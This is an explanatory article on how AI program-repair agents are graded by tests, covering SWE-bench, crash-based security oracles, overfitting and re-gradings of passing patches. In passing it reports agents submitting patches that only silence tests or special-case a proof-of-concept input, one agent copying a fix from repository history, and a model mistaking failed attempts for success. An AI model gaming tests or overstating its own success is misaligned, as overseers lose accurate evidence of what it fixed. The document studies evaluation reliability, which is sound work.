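# How tests decide what counts as a fix when AI program-repair agents are graded

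## What does it mean for a repair agent to pass?

Automated program repair uses software to fix defects in other software. Early tools, which predate large language models, tried small edits to a program until one passed the program's tests. Today the repairer is usually an agent, a language model with tools to read, edit and run code. Researchers still score repairs much as they did before, by running tests on the repaired program and counting the repair as a fix if the tests pass. But tests check only part of what a program can do, so a repair can pass and still be wrong, and this happens often enough to affect what the scores mean.

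A *bug*, or defect, is a mistake in a program's code that makes the program behave in a way its developers didn't intend. A *vulnerability* is a bug that an attacker can exploit, say to crash a server or read private data. Developers keep a program's code in a *repository*, a folder of files with the history of changes to them. Each saved change is a *commit*. A *patch* is text that lists the lines to delete from the code and the lines to add.

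A *test* is a small program that runs part of a larger one on a chosen input and compares what happens with what should happen. The *oracle* is whatever determines what should happen. It is usually an expected output written down by the test's author, but it can also be a crash detector, a reference program or a person. Projects accumulate tests over the years, and developers rerun the old ones after each change to check that old behaviour still works. Tests used this way are called *regression tests*.

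A small bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, shows how these fit together. Django has two validators for new usernames, one for ASCII names and one for names in any alphabet. Both used the regular expression `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few signs. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the `$`, meant to match the end of the name, also matches just before a trailing newline, so Django accepted "joe" followed by a line break. Grosse proposed replacing `^` and `$` with the stricter `\A` and `\Z`. The maintainers found that `^` already behaved like `\A` here and changed only the end, so the pattern is now `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`.

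### From the bug report to the patch

A repair agent works inside a *harness*, the software that sets its task, tools and limits and then grades its patch. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which the model gets a command line, a file editor and sometimes web access. The model acts, sees the result and acts again until it signals that it is done or runs out of steps. *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "agentic" for systems like this, where the model directs the run, and calls a system "procedural" if its designers set the workflow in advance.

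Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a walk-through of one such run. The agent looked through the repository, wrote a short script to reproduce the reported bug and ran it to confirm the failure. It then edited the source code, reran the script to see whether the failure had gone, and submitted after twelve steps. Other runs took more than a hundred. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarises a similar run on the Django bug, in which the agent found the cause, edited both regular expressions and tried them out with its own script, but did not run Django's test suite.

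The grade depends only on the patch, not on the agent's script or its conclusion that the bug is gone. The agent cannot see the *grading tests*, which decide the score, and Anthropic notes that its model often mistook a failed attempt for a success.

### Grading one SWE-bench task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced what became the standard benchmark for repair agents, with 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects on GitHub. OpenAI later selected 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked and named the subset SWE-bench Verified.

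Each SWE-bench task comes from an *issue*, which is a user's bug report or feature request, and a *pull request*, which is a proposed change to the code. Jimenez and colleagues kept only pull requests that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They split each one into a test patch, containing the changes to the test files, and a *reference patch*, containing everything else, which the benchmark treats as the correct fix. A *developers' test* is a test that developers add along with their fix to specify the behaviour they intended. SWE-bench takes its grading tests from the files that contain these tests.

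Brand and Denain (2025) write in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the agent receives only what a maintainer would see: the code before the fix and the text of the issue.

To learn which tests matter for a task, Jimenez and colleagues ran the changed test files without the reference patch and then with it. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are *fail-to-pass* tests, which check whether the issue is gone. Tests that passed both times are *pass-to-pass* tests, which check that the patch has not broken something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

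Debian's copy of *test_validators.py*, a test file from a later Django release, has examples of both kinds of check. Its two username tests each run a validator on a list of bad names, one of which ends in a newline, and pass only if the validator rejects every name. They fail with the old pattern and pass with the corrected one. Another test checks that Django rejects "42424242" as a password because it is all digits. A patch to the username validators should not change that result.

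Once the agent has handed in its patch, the harness works through a fixed sequence:

1. It resets the repository to the commit on which the developers based their fix.
2. It activates the software environment for that version of the project and installs the project.
3. It applies the test patch, which puts the developers' new and changed tests in place.
4. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch does not fit the files, the harness cleans up its formatting and tries again.
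5. It runs the test files that the test patch touched and records a pass or a fail for each test.
6. It looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in that record.

A task is *resolved* if all of its tests pass. There is no partial credit, so passing 51 of the 52 tests on the median task is a failure. A test missing from the record counts as failed, and a patch that the harness cannot apply scores zero. Jimenez and colleagues give an example from Sphinx, a documentation generator that misformatted one heading when a certain setting was on. A model edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. The patch failed because one of the tests generates documentation with the setting off.

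The harness never compares the text of the agent's patch with the reference patch. Grosse's `\A` and `\Z` would have done as well as the maintainers' version, because the two patterns accept exactly the same names. An agent can therefore pass with a solution that the developers did not think of. The result depends on which tests run, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the files in the test patch may not cover everything that an agent's patch can affect.

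The headline score is the *resolve rate*, the percentage of tasks that the agent resolved. An agent that resolves 300 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified scores 60%. However, SWE-bench's website defines the rate as a percentage of *submitted* tasks, so the same agent would score 75% if it had submitted only 400 patches. Some runs produce no verdict, for example because the test environment never started or the run timed out. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* counts these separately as errors.

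### Grading a security task by its crash

Security tasks often use a different oracle. Suppose an image viewer written in C sets aside room for 256 colours, and a malformed file declares 300. The viewer writes the last 44 past the end of that space, so an attacker can overwrite whatever is there with colours of their choice. The malformed file is a *proof of concept* (PoC), an input or small program that triggers the vulnerability, usually by crashing the vulnerable program. *Fuzzing* can find such inputs by running a program on many generated inputs and keeping those that make it fail.

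The viewer might otherwise keep running after the bad write, so developers compile it with a *sanitizer*, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory or does something undefined. The sanitizer prints a report with the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. This shows where the program crashed, but the *root cause*, the place where the program first goes wrong, may be elsewhere in the code. For example, the viewer crashes while it copies colours, but the mistake could be in the code that read the number 300 and never checked it.

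The agent receives the vulnerable version of the repository and a description of the bug, often with the sanitizer's report and sometimes with the PoC itself. Grading then goes roughly as Le and colleagues do it:

1. **Rebuild.** The harness compiles the program with the agent's patch. Code that no longer compiles fails here.
2. **Rerun the PoC.** The patch passes if the crash does not come back. Le and colleagues run each PoC ten times, because some vulnerabilities depend on timing and show up only in some runs. They count only crashes that belong to the vulnerability. A viewer that rejects the malformed file with an error message has done nothing wrong.
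3. **Run the regression tests.** These check that the program still does what it did before.

Le and colleagues add the developers' test as a further step. Security benchmarks differ a good deal in which of these checks they include.

The Django test specifies the correct behavior, which is to refuse a certain name, whereas rerunning the PoC in step 2 checks only that the program doesn't crash. The viewer could show the picture, report an error or display a blank window, and the result would be the same unless a regression test happened to cover that behavior.

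### Plausible patches and correct patches

Researchers call a patch *plausible* if it passes the grading tests and *correct* if it removes the defect on every input and keeps the intended behaviour. A harness can establish that a patch is plausible by running a few dozen tests, but testing can't establish that it is correct because nobody can run every input.

The invalid username in Django's tests is "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. A patch that made both validators reject that exact string, and changed nothing else, would pass every username test in the file, but the validators would still accept "Joe" followed by a newline. This is *overfitting to tests*, where a patch satisfies the particular tests but not the requirement behind them. The remaining defect is a *latent fault*, one that none of the grading tests reveals. An agent that cannot see the tests is unlikely to write this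 patch, but it can still write a plausible, wrong one through an honest mistake, such as misjudging how far the problem extends.

Le and colleagues distinguish three ways of arriving at a pass, all of which look identical on a leaderboard:

- The agent wrote a fix that the maintainers would have accepted.
- It wrote a patch that only silences the test. In the image viewer it might switch off colour support altogether, or add a special case for the PoC file.
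- It got hold of the answer. In one run that Le and colleagues describe, the repository still held the project's full history, and the bug report mentioned an earlier, related issue. The agent searched the history for that issue, found a commit with the very change that was needed, and followed it almost line for line.

A human developer would have searched the history too, and the copied patch may be correct. But copying makes the score unreliable evidence of the agent's ability, and more tests of the patch would not reveal this problem.

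For patches that are simply wrong, there is a standard measure. The *false discovery rate* is the share of the patches accepted by one check that a stronger check shows to be wrong:

false discovery rate = accepted patches that the stronger check shows to be wrong ÷ all accepted patches

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and 80 of its patches pass. Reviewers run a larger set of tests on those 80 and find that 12 are wrong. The false discovery rate is 12/80, or 15%. The resolve rate falls from 80% to 68%, so "15% of passes are wrong" and "the score is 12 percentage points too high" can describe the same result. The false discovery rate excludes the 20 patches that failed the original tests, even if some of them were good fixes. It also depends on how many wrong patches the larger test set catches. If that set missed three more, the true rate would be 15/80, or about 19%.

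### What people use the grade for

Pass rates are most visibly used to rank agents. If two agents are each credited with resolving 80% of the tasks but one has twice the false discovery rate, they tie on the leaderboard even though that agent has correctly fixed fewer tasks. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable because, as Yang and colleagues warn, the same benchmark name can refer to different versions of the tasks and to oracles of different strength.

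Scores also influence deployment decisions, such as whether to let an agent patch software with little supervision. Le and colleagues argue that a patch which stops the PoC but breaks part of the feature is worse than no patch, because it masks the vulnerability and gives false assurance. "Worse" is arguable when the patch blocks the only exploit in circulation, but a team that believes a vulnerability is fixed will probably stop looking at it.

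Developers also increasingly train new models on runs that passed a benchmark, either as examples to imitate or as the source of reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and feedback. When a wrong patch passes, it inflates the score, and the next model learns to write more patches like it.

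## Why can a test vouch only for the behaviour it exercises?

If a program has a fault, a test fails only when several things go wrong in order, and on many inputs they don't.

Consider an invented program that saves records, which are short blocks of text. One routine copies each record into a *buffer*, a fixed stretch of memory, here with room for 256 bytes:

```c
void copy_record(const char *src, size_t len) {
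    char buf[256];
    memcpy(buf, src, len);   /* copies len bytes, however many */
    save(buf, len);
}
```

Two parts of the program call this routine. The importer passes it records from files, and the receiver passes it records from the network. Neither checks the length. The PoC is a file with a 300-byte record, which goes through the importer and overwrites the 44 bytes after the buffer.

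### Four conditions for a test to fail

In *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, Voas and Miller describe a software failure as three events. An input makes the faulty code run, the run leaves an error in the program's state (the values in memory at that moment), and the error reaches an output. In *PIE*, short for propagation, infection and execution, Voas (1992) turned these events into three probabilities to estimate.

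Later versions add a fourth condition, because an output can be wrong in a place that nobody checks. Ammann and Offutt's version, as *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains it, requires the oracle to observe some part of the final state that is wrong. For the record program, the conditions are:

1. The faulty line runs. A test that never handles a record can't detect this bug.
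2. The state goes wrong. A 40-byte record runs the same line and does no harm. Only a record longer than 256 bytes overflows the buffer.
3. The error reaches an output. The extra bytes may land in memory that the program never reads again, in which case everything it saves or prints is still right.
4. The oracle checks that output. If the overflow garbles a log file but the test compares only the saved record, the test passes.

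The chance that a test detects the fault is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

P(detect) = P(line runs) × P(state goes wrong) × P(error reaches an output) × P(oracle checks it)

Suppose half of the project's tests handle a record, 2% of those use one longer than 256 bytes, 30% of overflows change some output, and the oracle checks the affected output half the time. The probability that a test fails because of the overflow is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0015, or about one in 670. If the 52 grading tests of the median SWE-bench task were drawn independently from such tests, the probability that at least one would fail is 1 − (1 − 0.0015)^52, or about 7.5%.

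A sanitizer helps a lot with the last two conditions because it stops the program at the bad write, so detection doesn't depend on a wrong output. If it caught every overflow, those two factors would rise to 1, and the chance of detection would be 1% per test and about 41% across all 52 tests. It doesn't help with the first two conditions, so someone still has to supply a long record.

These numbers are invented, but engineers can estimate such probabilities by experiment.

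Voas and Miller first count how often random inputs reach a given line. They then make small changes to the line and count how often the changed version leaves different values in memory. If 345 of 1,000 states differ, the estimate for the second condition is 0.345. Finally, they pause the program after the line, overwrite a variable with a random value, resume the program, and count how often the output changes. The method needs no oracle because it measures how visible a fault at that line would be, not whether the line has one.

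### Line coverage secures only the first condition

*Line coverage* is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. In the example, if every test ran the faulty line, the first factor would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the chance of detection from 0.0015 to 0.003, so the tests would still miss the bug nearly every time.

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) includes a function small enough to check by hand. Its faulty line multiplies a number by 3 instead of adding 2. If the result is positive, the function returns the remainder after dividing it by 4.

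| Input | Faulty line gives | Correct line gives | Faulty function returns | Correct function returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

All three inputs run the faulty line, but only 4 exposes the fault. With 1, the program's state stays correct. With 5, the state becomes incorrect, but taking the remainder removes the difference. The fault stays hidden for every odd positive input, so a tester who tried 1, 3, 5 and 7 would run the line four times and see four correct answers.

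Jahangirova and colleagues generated tests aimed at the faulty lines of Java methods with real faults and compared each run with the fixed version. Of 258,372 runs, 53.8% produced a visible difference. In all the others, the inputs never made the method's internal state go wrong, so checking its internal values would have caught nothing more.

Whole-program tests, such as rerunning a PoC, give an error more chances to disappear before it reaches the output. In 528 runs of Closure Compiler, a tool that compacts JavaScript, 60 (11.4%) contained an error that never reached the output file. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, since 41 of those 60 runs came from one bug.

 

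An older study that Jahangirova and colleagues cite found a much higher rate of masking, 78%, but it covered only 12 faults in one C program. All these comparisons used the fixed program as their oracle. An ordinary test checks only a few chosen outputs, so it would catch less.

Coverage is also a poor measure of a whole test suite's effectiveness. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong correlation between the two once they controlled for the number of tests.

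### Ten planted faults

Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, traced where tests miss faults in the part of a chat interface that rebuilds the conversation on screen from events that can arrive twice, late or out of order. They finalised a suite of twelve checks, then asked a reader to specify ten faults that the suite might miss. The reader knew the checks' titles but had not seen their inputs. Each fault was a single change to a correct program.

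The suite caught five. Xu and Tao replayed every test step by step on the correct and faulty versions and compared their internal states:

| What happened | Faults |
|---|---|
| The state went wrong and a check caught it | 5 |
| The state went wrong but no check could see it | 2 |
| The changed code ran but computed the same result | 3 |

The tests activated seven of the ten faults, but the oracles missed two of those. One of the two made the program store only the most recent event, so it would accept a duplicate if another event had arrived in between. The program's internal state was wrong during the tests, but no test sent such a duplicate. Checking the internal state would have caught this fault, and so would sending such a duplicate.

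The other three faults could be caught only with new test inputs. One made the program ignore the difference between upper and lower case when it compared session identifiers. No test used two identifiers that differed only in case, so a stricter check on the same inputs would not have caught the fault.

Xu and Tao then added five inputs, kept the existing oracles, and caught all five missed faults. They had predicted in writing which kind of input would expose which fault, and every prediction was correct. But they designed the inputs after studying those same faults, so the larger suite's ten out of ten doesn't show how well it would catch new ones. The original suite's five out of ten isn't a natural detection rate either, because the reader was trying to get faults past it.

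The study's original test suite had eleven checks. The correct program passed them and a version with many defects failed, which is the usual evidence that a suite works. Yet when Xu and Tao removed only the code that recognises repeated events, all eleven checks still passed. The repeated events in the tests carried old sequence numbers, so a separate guard rejected them.

SWE-bench selects fail-to-pass tests on similar evidence, namely that they fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. This shows that the tests can distinguish a complete fix from no fix, but not whether they can distinguish a complete fix from a partial one.

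### A pass depends on the oracle

A program that passes its tests is certain to be correct on the inputs they used only if the oracle is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts a wrong result. *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) makes this point and adds that oracles are rarely sound in practice, because they often check only some of a program's outputs and miss any error in the rest.

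The *oracle problem* is the problem of working out what a program should do on a given input. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define soundness and completeness against an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody has except in trivial cases. They class crash detection as an *implicit* oracle, which looks for obvious faults. It doesn't need a description of what the program is for, so it is easy to apply to thousands of programs.

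Generating more tests with a language model doesn't solve the oracle problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests were reasonably good at triggering faults in model-written code but detected very few of them, mainly because the expected results in the tests were wrong.

### Patches that the tests cannot tell apart

Suppose four agents each submit a patch for the record program. The first makes `copy_record` reject any record of exactly 300 bytes. The second checks the length in the importer. The third deletes the feature, so `copy_record` returns without doing anything. The fourth makes `copy_record` reject anything longer than 256 bytes.

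The harness can run three tests. The first reruns the PoC under a sanitizer. The second is a thin regression suite that imports one 40-byte record and compares the saved copy with the original. The third sends a 280-byte record through the receiver, again under a sanitizer.

| Patch | PoC, 300 bytes through the importer | Regression suite, 40 bytes through the importer | 280 bytes through the receiver | Correct? |
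|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject exactly 300 bytes | pass | pass | fail | no |
| Check length in the importer | pass | pass | fail | no |
| Delete the feature | pass | fail | pass | no |
| Check length in `copy_record` | pass | pass | pass | yes |

All four patches pass when the PoC is the only test. The deletion fails the regression suite, but only because the suite's oracle compares the saved copy. If the oracle checked only that the program exited normally, the deletion would pass all three tests. Similarly, the receiver test catches the first patch only because the test's author chose a new length instead of reusing the PoC's 300 bytes.

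A test suite accepts every patch that passes all its tests, so adding a test can only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged. Accepted patches all have the same test results, so the suite cannot rank them. The worse of two bad patches can even pass while the better one fails. With the PoC and the receiver test but no regression suite, a patch that deletes the feature counts as a fix and one that adds a check to the importer counts as a failure, although the importer check closes one of the two holes and keeps the program useful.

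A patch can pass all three tests and still be wrong. A fifth agent might write `len >= 256` instead of the correct `len > 256`, and the program would then reject a record of exactly 256 bytes, which fits. This patch would pass every test in the table.

*Partitioning Patches into Test-equivalence Classes for Scaling Program Repair* (Mechtaev, Tan and colleagues, 2017) formally defines this idea. Two programs are *test-equivalent* for a test if they belong to the same class under a relation that guarantees they both pass it or both fail it. In one of the paper's examples, a loop should count the odd numbers from 1 to *i*, and the only test checks that the answer is 2 when *i* is 4. A loop that counts the even numbers, or the numbers above 2, also passes this test.

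Mechtaev and colleagues found the same thing on a much larger scale in Libtiff, a library for image files. A bug there came from one wrong condition, and their tool considered 56,243 ways to rewrite it. On the test that exposed the bug, those rewrites produced only five different sequences of true and false. This saves the tool time, because one run gives the result for every rewrite that produces the same sequence. It is a problem for grading, because the test cannot separate a correct rewrite from a wrong one with the same sequence, although some of the 56,243 are presumably different ways of writing the same condition.

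In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) examined how many passing patches were wrong for two older repair tools, which built patches from templates. Across 69 defects in eight projects, the parts of the search spaces that the tools explored typically held hundreds to a thousand times as many wrong passing patches as correct ones. For the programming language PHP, the ratio was only in the tens, which Long and Rinard attributed to its test suite, at least ten times the size of any other in the set.

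Those ratios describe lists of mechanical edits, so they don't show how often today's agents are wrong. A language model reads the issue and the surrounding code, so it should produce a correct patch far more often than a template would. Long and Rinard concluded that a repair tool needs information beyond the tests to pick out correct patches. An agent has some of that information, but a harness that only runs tests has none.

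### Could better-chosen tests prove a patch correct?

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can, in principle, demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem requires the rule for choosing tests to be valid and reliable. The rule is *valid* if, whenever the program is wrong, it allows at least one set of tests that would fail. It is *reliable* if the sets it allows either all pass or all fail. When the rule has both properties, a single passing set is enough to show that the program is correct.

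The hard part is showing that a rule is reliable. For the buffer bug, a tester might use the rule "Send one overlong record through each caller." Against the patch that rejects exactly 300 bytes, this rule is valid because it allows a test with a 280-byte record, which would fail. But it isn't reliable, because it also allows a test that sends 300 bytes through both callers, which would pass. To make the rule reliable, the tester has to anticipate that kind of mistake. Goodenough and Gerhart show by example that running every statement, or even every path through the program, is usually not enough either.

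### What a run of passes says about the failure rate

Random testing offers a weaker guarantee but requires no guess about the fault. Let *p* be the probability that a program fails on an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* tests without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 300 tests the bound is 1%.

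Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a case where engineers could use this kind of reasoning. The software had to shut down a nuclear reactor on demand, and the utility wanted 99% confidence that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. The utility had a simulator that could produce demands representative of real operation, and the parties accepted that they could judge each response correctly.

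An early failure makes the requirement harder to meet, even after the fault is repaired, because it is evidence that the software is poor. Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian version of the rule initially requires 4,602 demands without a failure. If the system fails on demand 1,000 and engineers fix the fault, it must then complete another 5,635 without failing. Even that higher figure doesn't account for the possibility that the repair introduces a new fault.

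The formula would put the failure rate below about 6% for a median SWE-bench task, which has 52 tests. That number would be meaningless, because grading tests are not a random sample of how the program is used. Developers write a fail-to-pass test for a bug they already know about, and the pass-to-pass tests are the other tests in the same files. Fifty tests that each save a 40-byte record provide little more evidence about long records than one such test does. The true failure rate could be well above or below 6%.

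Voas and Miller propose combining passing tests with their estimates of how likely a fault would be to cause a failure. If any fault in a program would make at least 1% of random inputs fail, then 300 random tests without a failure give about 95% confidence that there is no fault. But a buffer overflow that needs an unusually long record may show up on far fewer than 1% of inputs. Planting faults is another way to estimate what a suite misses.

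For security, even a proper random sample of inputs is not enough, because an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose that one record in a million is longer than 256 bytes. The unpatched program would get through 300,000 random records without an overflow about 74% of the time, and it might run for years without trouble for ordinary users. An attacker who has read the code can send a 280-byte record on the first try. If the patch checks only the importer, the attacker can use the receiver instead. Fuzzing can try millions of inputs, but only ones that the fuzzer's method generates, and an attacker can choose others.

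## How often do passing fixes for ordinary bugs turn out wrong?

Researchers first systematically checked the passing patches of automated repair tools in 2015 and found that about nine in ten were wrong. Language models do much better, but re-gradings of SWE-bench suggest that roughly a tenth to a fifth of their passing patches are still wrong.

### How GenProg overfitted to its tests

GenProg, the best known of the early tools, starts from a C program and a test suite that the program partly fails. Smith, Barr and colleagues describe its search in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015):

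1. GenProg picks lines of code that run during the failing tests.
2. It creates a batch of random patches, which delete code at those lines or copy in code from elsewhere in the program.
3. It runs the tests on each patched program and scores the patch by how many it passes.
4. It keeps some of the patches, favouring high scores, and combines and alters them to make the next batch.
5. It stops as soon as a patch passes every test, or when time runs out.

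The search has only the tests to indicate what the program should do, and it accepts the first patch that passes them. Long and Rinard found that wrong passing patches can outnumber correct ones by hundreds to one. If a search space contains one correct patch and 200 wrong ones that pass, and the search tries them in random order, it has a 1 in 201 chance of stopping at the correct one.

The scores in step 3 don't help much either. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, point out that most defects in GenProg's benchmark had a single failing test. For those defects, the unrepaired program already passes all the other tests, so a partial fix scores no better than no patch.

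GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects. When Qi and colleagues reran the 414 published patches, 304 gave wrong output on inputs already in the test suite. They had passed because the test scripts were faulty. Most of the scripts for Libtiff checked only that the program exited normally, not that it produced the right image. For PHP, the harness used the patched version of PHP to run a test script written in PHP, so a patch that broke PHP could crash the script, and the harness could count the crash as a pass.

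That left 110 patches that really passed, of which five were correct. Two related tools, RSRepair and AE, did little better:

| Tool | Patches examined | Really passed | Correct | False discovery rate | Passing patches that only delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 95% | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 91% | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 89% | 22 |

The last column counts patches equivalent to removing a piece of code or making the program return or exit early. Typically, one test exposed a defect in a feature that no other test used, so a patch could pass the tests by removing the feature. One Libtiff defect was a faulty check for integer overflow. The passing patches removed the check, which brought back an old vulnerability that let remote attackers run their own code.

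Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or removes a statement. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, while GenProg had found passing patches for 18 and correct ones for two. By the benchmark's own measure, Kali did at least as well as GenProg, although only GenProg could write new logic.

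Better tests kept GenProg's wrong patches from passing but didn't lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues fixed the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg. It found 13 new patches that passed, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found no patches that passed. GenProg's search space probably contained few correct patches.

### Grading on tests that the tool never used

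Smith and colleagues measured overfitting more directly by grading patches on *held-out tests*, which the repair tool doesn't use during its search. This requires two good, independent test suites for the same program, so they used homework from a first-year C course. The model solutions to the six assignments were only 13 to 24 lines long, but students had submitted 998 distinct buggy versions.

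The instructor had written one test suite from the assignment's requirements. Smith and colleagues generated the other from the model solution, mostly with KLEE, a tool that looks for inputs to cover every branch of a program. They gave GenProg the instructor's tests and graded its patches on the generated ones. The median patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the generated tests. RSRepair, which the paper calls TrpAutoRepair, had the same median.

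This 75% is a share of tests rather than patches, so it can't be compared with the false discovery rates above. Patches were worse when the tool had only part of the instructor's test suite to work with. If the program already passed most of its tests, a patch was more likely to break held-out behaviour than to repair it.

The students overfitted about as much as the tools did. They couldn't see the instructor's tests, but after each submission a grading program showed them how many they had passed, and they could resubmit as often as they liked before the deadline. Hiding the tests may therefore not prevent overfitting if the programmer keeps getting a score back.

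Lo, Le Goues and colleagues (2018) found that overfitting also occurs in tools that derive patches by logically analyzing the program rather than by random search.

### What stronger checks find in SWE-bench passes

A SWE-bench agent can't search for a passing patch the way GenProg did, because it doesn't see the grading tests or a running score. Its passing patches can still be wrong, and several groups have checked how often they are.

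In an early check, *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read the patches from one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, that passed on SWE-bench Verified. They judged 12.5% of them incorrect and another 9.8% incomplete. Their better-known figure of 55% "suspicious" passes also includes tasks that leaked the solution.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 877 passing patches from three agents that had each resolved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's tests, not only the test files that the developers had changed with their fix, and found that 7.8% of the patches had broken something.

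The study then used a tool called PatchDiff to look for errors that no existing test would catch. PatchDiff gives a language model the agent's patch, the reference patch and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each candidate test 20 times on both versions and discards tests whose results vary by chance.

In SymPy, an algebra library, creating the ordinary point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about "imaginary coordinates". One agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error and passed the grading tests, but SymPy would now accept a point whose coordinates really were imaginary. The developers had fixed the check itself. PatchDiff produced a test that tried to create an imaginary point, and only the developers' version rejected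 it.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%), but a difference is not necessarily an error. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong and four were right. They couldn't settle the other 51, because neither the issue nor the repository specified the behaviour that differed. For example, one agent fixed a crash in the plotting library Matplotlib that occurred when users saved a figure to reload later. With the agent's fix, the reloaded figure lost its link to the drawing canvas. The developers' version kept the link, but the issue didn't mention the canvas.

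If 22/77 of the 260 differing patches are wrong, that makes about 74. The full test suites had caught another 23 that PatchDiff missed, for a total of 97 wrong patches out of 877, or about 11%. If those patches didn't count as fixes, the agents' scores would fall by about six percentage points on average. If all 51 unsettled patches were also wrong, the estimate would rise from 11% to about 31%.

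Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something unrelated to the issue. Six fixed only part of the problem, three contained irrelevant changes that did harm, and two had plain coding errors, such as referring to an exception type that the file never defined. Running the project's full test suite would have caught only 11 of the 22.

### Added tests and changes in rank

Wang and colleagues needed people to judge each difference, which is impractical for a whole leaderboard. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write extra tests that anyone can run on later submissions. If an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case.

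One of the new tests concerns Seaborn, a plotting library that failed to fit a curve when data were missing. The original test used data with gaps in both the *x* and the *y* values. An agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed the new one, in which only *x* had a gap.

UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. That rate applies only to tasks known to have weak tests, so it doesn't describe passing patches in general.

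The researchers also found that SWE-bench's harness, which reads test results from a text log, misread results that ran over more than one line. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting this error changed the lists of required tests for more than half the tasks and exposed 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified that had wrongly been marked as passing, some of which the new tests had also caught.

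With both corrections, 11 of the 45 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard changed rank, as did 18 of the 44 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. The changes in score were small, but a few wrong patches can change the order of agents with close scores. Amazon's agent, in first place, lost seven of its 275 passes, and the runner-up, devlo, lost three of its 271, which left them tied at 53.6%.

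*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a newer re-grading, found much larger effects. It strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, first by adding tests for code that the original tests didn't exercise. It also had a model write plausible but wrong patches, then added tests to catch any that still passed. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches from the top 30 agents that had previously passed. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

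| Re-grading | Passing patches checked | Stronger check | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112, from one agent | Reading the patches | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | All existing tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | All existing tests, PatchDiff and inspection of a sample | About 11% |
| UTBoost | 584, on 26 tasks with weak tests | Added tests | 15.7% |
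| SWE-ABS | 11,041, from 30 agents | Added tests | 19.8% |

These rates differ partly because the agents differ and partly because the checks treat unspecified behaviour differently. Wang and colleagues' 11% excludes every patch they couldn't classify as right or wrong. A generated test checks for a particular result, and if that result comes from the reference patch, the test may reject a reasonable alternative such as the Matplotlib fix.

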